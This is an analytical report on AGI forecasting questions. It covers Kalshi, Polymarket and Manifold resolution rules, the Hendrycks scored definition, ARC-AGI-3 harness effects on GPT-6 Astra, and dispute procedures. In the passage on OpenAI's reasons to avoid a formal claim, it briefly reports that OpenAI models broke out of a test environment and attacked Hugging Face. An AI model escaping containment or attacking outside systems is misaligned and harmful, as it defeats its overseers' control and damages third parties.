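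The experts had no role in the prediction markets, since none of the three rules requires verification. If OpenAI had announced AGI in December 2025 and the panel had disagreed a month later, the contracts would presumably still have paid out. On the Manifold question for 2025, one trader thought that the $100 billion threshold would prevent a declaration for years, and another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI.

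The agreement could still affect the price by changing OpenAI's willingness to claim AGI, but the direction isn't obvious. A successful declaration would have been worth a lot of money to OpenAI, and the April terms removed that incentive. They also removed the risk of a failed declaration, which would have meant public contradiction by experts and probably a fight with OpenAI's most important partner.

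Traders hardly reacted to the change. The price of an announcement in 2026 was 15% on Kalshi before it and 12% to 14% on Polymarket after it. Such prices should fall as the deadline approaches, because less time is left for an announcement. If traders give a 13% chance for a full year and the chance is the same every day, the chance for the last 211 days is about 8%. Polymarket's price with 211 days left was 12%, so traders may have thought an announcement had become somewhat more likely, although the difference could be noise in a market this small.

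### What the prices measure

An announcement requires a system that OpenAI could plausibly call AGI, a definition under which it qualifies, and a decision to say so in public. The price combines all of this in one number:

**chance of an announcement = (chance that OpenAI thinks it has AGI × chance that it then says so) + (chance that it doesn't think so × chance that it says so anyway)**

Kalshi's price of 44% for an announcement before 2030 is consistent with very different beliefs about whether OpenAI will think it has AGI. A trader might think there is an 80% chance that OpenAI's leaders will believe they have AGI by then, a 50% chance that they would announce it if they believed it, and a 20% chance that they would announce it if they didn't. That comes to 40% + 4%, or 44%. Another trader might put the first probability half as high, at 40%, and the other two at 95% and 10%, which comes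 to 38% + 6%, also 44%.

Brockman's remarks help estimate the middle term in this formula. In September, OpenAI's president personally believed the company had reached AGI, but its launch material didn't claim this. So even when somebody senior at the company is convinced, a formal announcement may not follow quickly.

The definition matters because OpenAI has used several. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and the 2023 agreement defined AGI in terms of profits. In March 2025 the company wrote that it now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. If so, there is no obvious day to announce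 it.

Astra doesn't clearly meet the charter's definition. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. A company formally claiming that its system outperformed people at most valuable work would have to explain these scores, even though they aren't shares of the economy and human workers wouldn't score 100% either. "Generally smarter than humans" is easier to defend for a model that makes progress on open problems in mathematics.

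OpenAI also has reasons to talk about AGI, or avoid it, that have little to do with the model. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term with no downside to using it. That seems right for a remark at a briefing but less so for a formal claim. Astra came out only weeks after other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused part of Astra's training in response. A formal statement that the company had created AGI would have given regulators and critics an obvious reason to demand more control over it. A false or exaggerated claim could also lead to lawsuits from investors or customers.

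Brockman's wording avoided most of this. OpenAI got headlines about the arrival of AGI, and its president can still say he was only giving his opinion. A formal claim becomes less likely if OpenAI can get the publicity without one. But executives who repeat such remarks tend to become less careful, and one careless sentence may be enough to satisfy Polymarket's rule.

Some executives are reluctant to use the term "AGI" at all. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, but OpenAI signed an agreement that depended on it two months later. An executive who dismisses the term may therefore still use it.

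An announcement also differs from most events that people forecast because a few people can decide to make it happen, and they know before anyone else. Kalshi bans anyone with important non-public information from trading on the any-company series, along with employees of the organisations on its list of sources. That list includes "company", so the ban presumably covers the staff of whichever company makes the announcement. The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. A sudden rise in the price of one of these contracts could therefore reflect inside information, or just a reaction to news about Jensen Huang.

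### OpenAI or any company

Even within Kalshi, the two series imply different dates for an AGI announcement. The closest available prices date from six days apart, 28 March for the any-company series and 3 April for the OpenAI series.

| Announcement before | OpenAI, 3 April 2026 | Any company, 28 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 15% | – |
| 1 January 2028 | 26% | – |
| 1 April 2028 | – | 51% |
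| 1 July 2028 | – | 48% |
| 1 January 2029 | – | 56% |
| 1 January 2030 | 44% | 57% |
| 1 January 2031 | – | 62% |

The any-company prices cross 50% in 2028, around August if the out-of-order price for April is ignored. The OpenAI prices don't reach 50%, but they would around the end of August 2030 if they kept rising at the nine points a year implied for 2028 and 2029. Replacing "OpenAI" with "any company" therefore makes the date about two years earlier, or at least 16 months earlier without the extrapolation.

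The two columns share only one deadline, 1 January 2030, where they differ by 13 points. Traders gave a 56% chance that OpenAI wouldn't have announced AGI by then. If the two rules had the same wording, the 13 points would be the chance that another company had announced AGI but OpenAI hadn't, which is a little under a quarter of that 56%. The any-company rule is stricter about wording, so the share traders had in mind may have been larger.

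This is arguably too low. The any-company series depends on the least cautious company that qualifies, and a private company needs only a verifiable identity and coverage by two of the listed news sources. An obscure start-up has much less to lose than OpenAI from an exaggerated claim, and much more to gain from the attention. If 100 such companies each had an independent 0.5% chance per year of officially claiming AGI (these inputs are also invented), the chance of at least one claim in a year would be 39%. Such a claim would resolve the series but would be very little evidence of what AI could do.

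The counterargument is that companies have been free to claim AGI without evidence for years, yet the series was still open in June 2026. Either such claims are rarer than they seem, or companies prefer phrases such as "AGI-level", which sound nearly as good but don't count under the rule.

By 8 June, the any-company prices had risen to 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031, so the median was still before 2029. The 14-point rise in ten weeks for the 2030 deadline may be less important than it looks, because the March price was odd. It implied a 1% chance that the first announcement would come during 2029 and a 5% chance that it would come during 2030, which traders had no obvious reason to believe.

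### How little money is involved

Such oddities more likely arise because hardly anyone trades these contracts. By 3 June, trades on Polymarket's OpenAI contract totaled about $78,000. Orrery's page shows $10 of trading in 24 hours in May. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* lists individual trades from the same month, including several for less than $2 and one for about $50. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in one week in late 2025.

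With so little money on the other side, a single buyer with a few thousand dollars could probably move the price by several points, and other traders would have little reason to correct it. Suppose a trader in June thought the true chance of an announcement was 8% when Polymarket's price was 12%. A NO share would cost 88 cents and be worth 92 cents on average, a gain of about 4.5% for tying up the money for seven months. Most people who understood the rule that well could find a better investment, so a difference of a few points between two of these prices could easily persist for months.

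## Questions that rest on a scored definition of AGI

A question writer who doesn't want to rely on companies' claims can define AGI as a score above a set threshold. Evaluators can produce a score without recruiting the judges and human participants needed for a long Turing test, but the result depends on how they calculate it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known definition of this type. Hendrycks also led the work on the MMLU exam in the strong question. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, measured on a scale from 0% to 100%.

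### Ten abilities and a total

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some tests are more closely correlated than others. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory summarizes a century of such results as three levels of ability. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones, such as associative memory, are at the bottom. Most of the major IQ tests now follow the theory, explicitly or not.

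*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Their definition therefore has nothing like the strong question's robot test. They turn the remaining abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
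|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
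| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some sources give GPT-5's score as 58%, probably from an earlier version of the paper. The domain scores in the current version add up to 57, so 57% is the figure to use.

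Each domain has smaller parts with their own tests. Commonsense, for example, is worth two points, with no partial credit. To earn them, a system must exceed 85% on one dataset and 80% on another without a search tool. In science, a system earns both points by getting top marks in two of the physics, chemistry and biology exams that American students take for college credit. The guideline for sentence-level reading is 85% on Winogrande, which GPT-4 would have met with its score of 87.5%, although it fell short of the weak question's 90%.

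Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat these datasets as necessary but not sufficient. They want graders to rephrase questions, in case a developer has trained its model on the originals, and to use better tests as they appear. Anyone can grade a system, and readers can decide whether the grade is reasonable.

Few people seem to have taken up the offer. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a comparable score for a 2026 model. GPT-6 Astra would presumably score much higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, but its total score is unknown.

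### A market with a threshold of 95%

Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a system that customers outside its developer can use to score above 95%. Hendrycks and his coauthors, or a third party whose method is "credibly commensurate" with theirs, must produce the score within six months of the system's release. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September 2026, so somebody would have to score it by early March 2027. If nobody did, Astra couldn't resolve the market however capable it was, though a later model still could.

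On 14 December 2025, Manifold traders put 12% on such a release before 2027, 44% before 2030 and 60% before 2032. A straight line between the last two figures crosses 50% around October 2030. Six weeks earlier, the figures had been 19% before 2027 and 42% before 2030, so traders had become more doubtful about the near term but not the longer term. The market seems to have had only 11 traders.

The published scores are in whole points, so a system needs at least 96 out of 100. GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100, and a successor with the same strengths would have to gain 39 of those points.

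Suppose a system gets full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. It scores 9 × 10%, or 90%, and the market stays open. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example to warn that the total can mislead, because the system would have a form of "amnesia". It could prove theorems and hold a fluent conversation, but it couldn't recall that conversation the next day.

The threshold gives a sensible answer in this case, but it can also give strange ones. A system that was perfect except for GPT-5's score on speed would get 93% and fail, partly because it was slow with a mouse. Associative memory, which includes learning a user's preferences and the steps of a procedure, is worth only four points. A system that had none of it but was otherwise perfect would get 96% and pass, even though most employers would prefer the slow system.

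### How another weighting would change the result

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Their definition has one domain for knowledge and two for long-term memory (storage and retrieval), while the older list of 16 abilities has two types of knowledge and combines storage and retrieval into one ability. (Newer versions of the theory also separate them.) With the older grouping, a system that lacked only storage would lose five points instead of ten and score 95%. The market would still stay open because its rule requires a score *above* 95%, but it would resolve if the rule said "at least 95%".

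Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the use of an ordinary average, because brilliance at mathematics can then make up for having no memory. He uses a family of averages instead:

**average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)**

Here each *s* is a domain score and *p* determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Negative values of *p* penalise weak domains even more. Fourati's final measure is the mean of the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

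The table applies several rules to the system that lacks only storage. All the figures except Fourati's 24% and the standard 57% are calculations from the domain scores.

| Rule | Perfect except for storage | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 10% each | 90% | 57% |
| Two domains for knowledge, one for long-term memory | 95% | 64% |
| Storage at 20%, the other nine sharing 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Fourati's measure | 38% | 24% |
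| Score of the weakest domain | 0% | 0% |

A question with a threshold of "at least 90%" would resolve under the top two rules but not under the others. The choice of domains can matter even more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50% on its measure of generality.

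Fourati is right that an average can hide a total failure, but his alternative has a problem with zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he substitutes a tiny number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Substituting 0.1% would give about 31%. He also defends his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard its designers made the problems.

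Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to publish all ten domain scores alongside the total. The domain scores give a better understanding of a system, but a forecasting question has to resolve yes or no. A question writer could require a minimum score in every domain as well as a high total. The question would then be a test bundle again, and long-term memory storage would probably be the last requirement to be met.

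It also isn't obvious what counts as memory. Many developers get around the lack of long-term storage by giving a model a very long input or letting it search its old notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and suggest that real storage might involve continual changes to the model itself. A strict grader could give zero to a product that reliably remembers its users, while a lenient one could give it most of the ten points. There are only four points to spare, so this choice alone could decide how the market resolves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves memory conditions, weights and the method of combining scores to whoever applies it.

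### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments, show how much memory conditions can matter. To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game's current state, sends its moves back and controls what it can still see from earlier moves.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

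| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose someone had written a question about whether any AI would score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, without specifying a harness. Any of the six results with the Provider Adapter would resolve it YES, but none of those with the Standard harness would. Requiring the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, to verify the score wouldn't settle which results count, because it produced both sets.

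The argument for the Standard harness is that it treats every company's model the same way. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The argument for the Provider Adapter is that people don't lose their train of thought between moves, so a model that can keep only its notes is at a disadvantage. Customers can also use the features the adapter enables, and a forecaster who cares about what the product can do would want them on. Both arguments are reasonable, so the question's text has to specify the harness. ARC Prize now labels the two sets of results separately on its leaderboard.

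The dispute began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news outlets, including TNW, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra's score needed both a better model and a better harness. If retained reasoning tripled a score of about 7.8%, Sol would have reached roughly 23%, still far below 80%.

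ARC Prize also tried a set-up called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra built small libraries of tools for individual games, including a maze solver. ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such help.

Manifold's questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, differ in what help they allow the AI. *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* includes options for scores on the exam and specifies "no tools". *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* allows unlimited computing power but bans "external assistance", which could rule out search engines as well as human helpers, or only human helpers.

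### The case for and against numbers

The best argument for a numerical criterion is that forecasters can check it. Two people who disagree about whether a model is intelligent can still agree that it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. A series of scores also shows progress, while an announcement market doesn't show how close a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that without concrete measurements, people change the criteria for AGI whenever machines meet them.

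But published numbers can change. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that after the launch, OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it reported for Astra (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. A draft for journalists had also given the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, not 99.9%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small adjustments to find the highest score. Both ARC-AGI-3 scores appear in ARC Prize's results at different levels of effort, so OpenAI probably replaced one genuine result with another. The resolution of a question with a 99% threshold would still have depended on which score the resolver used.

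Organisers also replace tests that become too easy. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, is an average of ten benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how version 4.0 dropped three tests that the leading models had largely mastered and added three less familiar ones. This would have changed the meaning of any open forecasting question about a score of 60 on the index that didn't name a version.

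Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of this by defining tasks instead of fixed datasets, so graders can replace an outdated test without changing the definition. The definition should therefore last longer than one based on a fixed dataset, which quickly becomes outdated. But the score is harder to check, because graders must judge whether a system has really mastered each task and may not all arrive at the same number.

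A system with a high score may also be unable to do a job. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis found that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on GDPval-AA v2, which tests workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and that it also did worse at customer support. ARC Prize doesn't count a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals that most real situations lack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

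In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd compares GPT-5's 57% with what most office jobs require. He noted that leading models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game, which takes days but is much simpler than most of those jobs. That example is out of date, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. His broader point still holds, because most tasks in the ten domains take minutes, and a system could do well on all of them without being able to work unsupervised for a week.

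Other critics doubt that any list of tests can capture general intelligence. *A bad definition of AGI* describes having a language model make a change and then asking it whether the change was a good idea. The model's answer was, in effect, absolutely not. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the haircut you wanted and then tells you it looks awful. On this view, models lack something that most people have and that nobody has yet defined. Even if that is true, a forecasting question can't be resolved using a quality that nobody can define.

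*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a related objection, that a bad measure can be worse than a vague idea. For example, someone who defined happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day would understand happiness less well than before. The post's evidence is now dated, because it lists models that scored close to 0% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5 Pro later scored about 18%. The objection is still a good one against treating a benchmark score as the meaning of AGI. It matters less for forecasting itself, because predicting smiles is fine as long as nobody reports the result as a forecast of happiness. Manifold's market at least puts "Hendrycks definition >95%" in its title, though a journalist reporting its date for AGI could easily leave that out.

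## Who resolves an AGI question, and how disputes are decided

Someone has to decide whether a score, a conversation or a press release meets a question's criteria. AGI questions require more judgment than most, and on Manifold and Polymarket the people who decide can also bet on the answer.

### Metaculus

Metaculus's administrators can close a question without answering it. Metaculus calls a question ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's text doesn't cover them, or when the question rested on a false assumption. In either case, forecasts on the question don't count towards anyone's score.

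Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023. The question about the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which resolved as ambiguous in 2021, would probably be annulled today because it depended on a contest that had already ended.

Administrators can also clarify a question while it is open, but they are supposed to consider whether this would be unfair to people who have already forecast. They think a clarification is most appropriate if the question is new, if its criteria contradict each other, or if the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning much. Their comment about informed judges in the weak question's Turing test fits the last description. If the administrators also dropped the limit on SAT exams in the training data, that change fits less well because it made the test much easier, though it was arguably sensible.

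Administrators can change a question's result if they find that they resolved it wrongly given the information available at the time. None of the main AGI questions seems to have had its result changed this way.

Metaculus reserves Resolution Councils for questions that may be in the top 1% for impact. A council is one or more people, named in the criteria, who have the authority to settle the question. The older wordings of the weak and strong questions similarly let the question's author and two AI experts decide.

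Nobody bets money on Metaculus, so its staff have little to gain from one answer over another. Some questions, such as *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (which resolved No), belong to competitions with cash prizes, but Metaculus bars its employees and their households from entering.

A more relevant bias comes from the need for somebody to bring the administrators evidence. Metaculus warns question writers that a heavy burden of proof favours No. On a question about when something will happen, such a burden favours a late date.

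### Manifold

The creator of a Manifold market can bet on it and then resolve it. Manifold's guidelines leave creators a lot of freedom and specify when moderators can step in.

If the answer is obvious, a moderator can settle the market straight away, provided the creator has been inactive for two weeks. Otherwise the moderator has to ask the creator first and wait a day. If the criteria have arguably been met but people disagree about how to read them, moderators try to get the creator to decide, which can take a couple of months. If the creator doesn't decide, three moderators can settle the market if they all agree that one reading is much better than the other. If they can't agree, the market resolves as N/A, which cancels the trades.

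Moderators can reverse a creator's decision if everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria. If the decision is poor but defensible, they can only comment on it. Even a creator who profits a lot from an ambiguous decision gets the benefit of the doubt and a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. Repeat offenders may face a fine or a ban.

These rules protect creators who write vague questions. If a question lists four tests and the system has failed one, moderators can easily tell that a YES is wrong, but a creator can defend almost any decision on a question that just says "AGI".

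Traders dislike N/A resolutions because these can take back profits they made years earlier. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends settling most ambiguous outcomes at a percentage instead. If three-quarters of an event seems to have happened, YES shares pay 75% of their full value.

### Kalshi

According to *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a Kalshi staff member with good judgement decides whether events satisfy the criteria. Kalshi also issues clarifications during trading, which can change which outcome appears most likely.

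In January 2026, after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Kalshi opened a market on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on 1 June. For months, most traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On 15 April, Kalshi announced that if the market ended that day, it would resolve in favour of Maduro, who was in jail in New York, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president. The price of his contracts rose sharply and hers fell sharply, as Mint reported in June.

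About a month before the clarification, a trader had posted on Kalshi's forum about a possible "serious mispricing opportunity", then pointed out the ambiguity to a staff member. Kalshi says traders can't profit from such reports because they can't predict what a clarification will say. But even without knowing the ruling in advance, a trader should buy a share that costs 5 cents if the chance of a favourable ruling is above 5%. Someone could do the same with an AGI contract by buying cheap YES shares and then asking Kalshi whether a remark like Brockman's counts.

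Kalshi charges fees on trades whichever side wins, so it has no obvious financial interest in a particular answer. But it also judges complaints about rules it wrote. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, proposed rules in June 2026 that list "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract. Contracts that never define AGI could be prohibited on this ground, although it is much easier to establish whether a company claimed to have AGI than whether it has it.

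### Polymarket and the UMA vote

On Polymarket, a contested outcome goes through several steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, a deposit they lose if the proposal turns out to be wrong. For some contracts, only approved accounts can do this.
2. Anyone who disagrees has about two hours to challenge the proposal with a bond of their own. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. A first challenge normally leads to a new proposal. If somebody challenges that one too, the question goes to the holders of the UMA token.
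4. Token holders debate the question on the chat platform Discord and vote. Someone with more tokens has more votes.
5. Voters in the minority lose some of their tokens.

Polymarket's staff used to decide disputes. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company handed the job to UMA in early 2022, when Polymarket settled with the CFTC. The change supported the company's argument that it was an offshore platform beyond the reach of US regulation. Polymarket has still overruled UMA's voters on rare occasions.

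The penalty for minority votes directly rewards agreement with the majority, although it is supposed to push people towards the correct answer. A token holder who thinks a contract should pay out, but expects most others to vote against it, does better by voting against it too. The result will be a literal reading if everyone expects everyone else to follow the text, but voters may instead follow a few large holders whom they expect to get their way.

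Large holders have a lot of influence. A Wall Street Journal analysis of the year to May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, and nothing prevents them from voting on their own bets. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

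A Polymarket spokeswoman replied that only 0.2% of the platform's contracts go to a UMA vote. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money.

The 0.2% figure is reassuring about Polymarket as a whole but a poor guide to AGI contracts. Most contracts presumably go undisputed because their outcomes are obvious, whereas a contract on whether somebody has "announced" an undefined thing is much more likely to need a vote. The Journal's figures show that traders can't assume the voters are neutral. Conflicts of interest may not have changed any results, though, since a voter's stake may have been tiny or their side may have won easily.

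One voter, known as Scout, admitted to the Journal that he regularly bet on disputes while voting on them. He argued that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He may well be right, and this is a particular problem for Polymarket's AGI contract, because so little money is traded on it that hardly anyone would gain much by corrupting the vote or have a strong reason to study the contract's wording.

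### The Strategy clarification

Polymarket can also change how a rule applies before any vote. On 1 June 2026 Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, disclosed that it had sold some the previous week. Polymarket's contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May was still open for trading because the outcome was in dispute. Hunter Guo, a student in London, bought thousands of shares that would pay out if Strategy had sold by the deadline.

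Polymarket then explained in a published note that the disclosure didn't count because the news had to be out by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May. Mint reports that Guo lost $35,000 and that 1,838 accounts had bet a total of $3.8 million on a sale.

Guo argued that the rule depended on whether Strategy had sold bitcoin by the deadline, not on whether the world had found out by then. On a plain reading he was right. Experienced traders replied that Polymarket had refused to consider late information in the past, and that contracts might otherwise never be finally settled. This is a good reason to have a cutoff, but Polymarket should have put the cutoff in the rule. Newcomers who had read only the contract could not have predicted the ruling without knowing the platform's precedents.

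The clarification replaced the date of an event with the date of its publication. For a bitcoin sale the two were a few days apart, but for AGI they could be years apart. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI largely avoids the problem because an announcement is public as soon as the company makes it. A contract on whether a system would *exist* by the end of 2026 would have this problem. If a company finished the system in December and revealed it in January, the contract's plain wording would support resolving it YES, but the Strategy precedent would support NO.

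Traders have little advance guidance on how Polymarket will clarify a rule. Its *Market Clarifications* says that a clarification may broaden the rule, narrow it, adjust it for an unforeseen case or leave the matter to UMA, and that the company doesn't usually give detailed reasons. A clarification that narrows a rule can contradict what most traders had assumed.

### AGI markets that depend on someone's judgement

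*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* is based on Metaculus's weak AGI question but doesn't use its strict criteria. It resolves YES if weak AGI has been achieved and "industry experts" agree. When traders asked what this meant, the creator replied that he would resolve it YES if he thought a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed, and that he would use common sense to decide whether there was a consensus.

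He was also betting on NO. He expected AI to reach weak AGI in time but doubted that the experts would recognise it. His bet was therefore partly a forecast of the experts' opinions, and he would decide what those opinions were. The price was 29% in March 2025.

One trader refused to bet because industry experts would exaggerate what their own products could do, which he compared to asking a car salesman how good the car is. Another asked what would happen if a system clearly couldn't play *Montezuma's Revenge* but experts called it weak AGI anyway. The creator's rule implied a YES resolution, although Metaculus's question would stay open. Someone objected that nobody would remove SAT exams from a model's training data, but learned that this no longer mattered because the market relied on experts instead of the strict criteria.

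The market was due to resolve on 1 January 2026. Metaculus's question was still open then, and experts had no obvious consensus that weak AGI had arrived, so NO would have been the natural ruling.

Other creators have tried to make the judgement more predictable. In Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, the creator listed some tasks and promised to resolve the market once he could easily get a single AI to do more than five of them. He limited his own stake to less than 50 mana. In November 2025 he decided that this had happened and resolved every deadline from "before 2026" onwards as YES. An "AGI" market has therefore already resolved YES, though only 24 people traded on it and the creator chose the tasks to suit himself.

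Some questions are resolved by a poll of users. One market on Manifold concerned a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could soon be as smart as a "generally educated human". The market's creator planned to run a one-week poll at the end of 2025. A trader asked whether the poll would explain what Amodei had said, since he had described how the model would seem to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. Including that context could change many people's answers.

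Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* is decided by a poll repeated every year until more than half the respondents say yes. This avoids having to define AGI in advance, but it depends on someone running the poll. A commenter reminded the creator, who was taking a break from the site, that the 2024 poll was due.

When a market's creator leaves for good, traders can no longer rely on what they knew about how that person would decide. This happened with Manifold's market on whether OpenAI would hint at having AGI. One trader had been fairly confident that the creator cared about actual AGI and wouldn't resolve the market YES on a technicality. After the creator deleted their account, the trader had "no clue" how literally the moderators would take the criteria.

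### The yearly "Will we get AGI before..." series

The same thing happened on a larger scale to a series of markets by a user called RemNi, with one market for each year into the 2040s. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, used the series as a source on when AGI might arrive, and called the markets' criteria "relatively subjective" but good enough.

The markets all define AGI as an AI that could in theory do all the intellectual work a person can, and that learns quickly and from experience. The definition doesn't include any tests. A market resolves YES if such a system "is created and publicly announced" before the deadline.

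Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* shows that the markets for "before 2024" and "before 2025" had both resolved NO by April 2025. Nobody seems to have objected, since hardly anyone thought AGI had arrived. A vague definition causes few disputes as long as every reading of it gives the same answer.

By then RemNi had deleted the account. A moderator called dreev asked traders whether the series should follow another question, such as Metaculus's strong question or Manifold's *AGI When?*. They raised several objections:

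- None of the proposed substitutes tested whether a system could learn quickly and from experience. Some traders considered this the most important part of the definition and had bet on NO because of it.
- A Turing test rewards deception, which the big laboratories are trying to train out of their models, so it might be passed a year or two after AGI arrived.
- The moderators involved shouldn't have positions in any of these markets, because traders were already betting on which substitute would be chosen.
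- Cancelling the series with N/A would take back years of profits, although one user preferred this to a change of definition.

One trader asked why the criteria should change just because the creator had left. The moderator replied that people wanted only to settle what phrases like "learns quickly" meant, not to change the criteria. He added that the description was only clear enough to show that AGI hadn't arrived yet.

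The discussion was still going on two months before the market's deadline. On *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, dreev disclosed that he was "betting heavily on NO" across the series. He expected a standard based on remote work to be harder to meet than a strict Turing test. He leaned towards the Turing test so that nobody could accuse him of favouring his own bets, but he could tell that most traders wouldn't like it.

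On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, added a rule to the series. It appears on the pages for later years, including Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* and *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. The rule ties each market to Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, which dreev created. If dreev's market resolves NO for the year in question and every earlier year, the market in the series also resolves NO. If dreev's market resolves YES, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty".

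This is the clearest case of an AGI question whose rules changed after trading began. The question also resolves NO automatically but needs a second decision to resolve YES. The extra decision may be a sensible precaution with such a vague definition, but it makes YES shares worth less than they would be if both answers were automatic.

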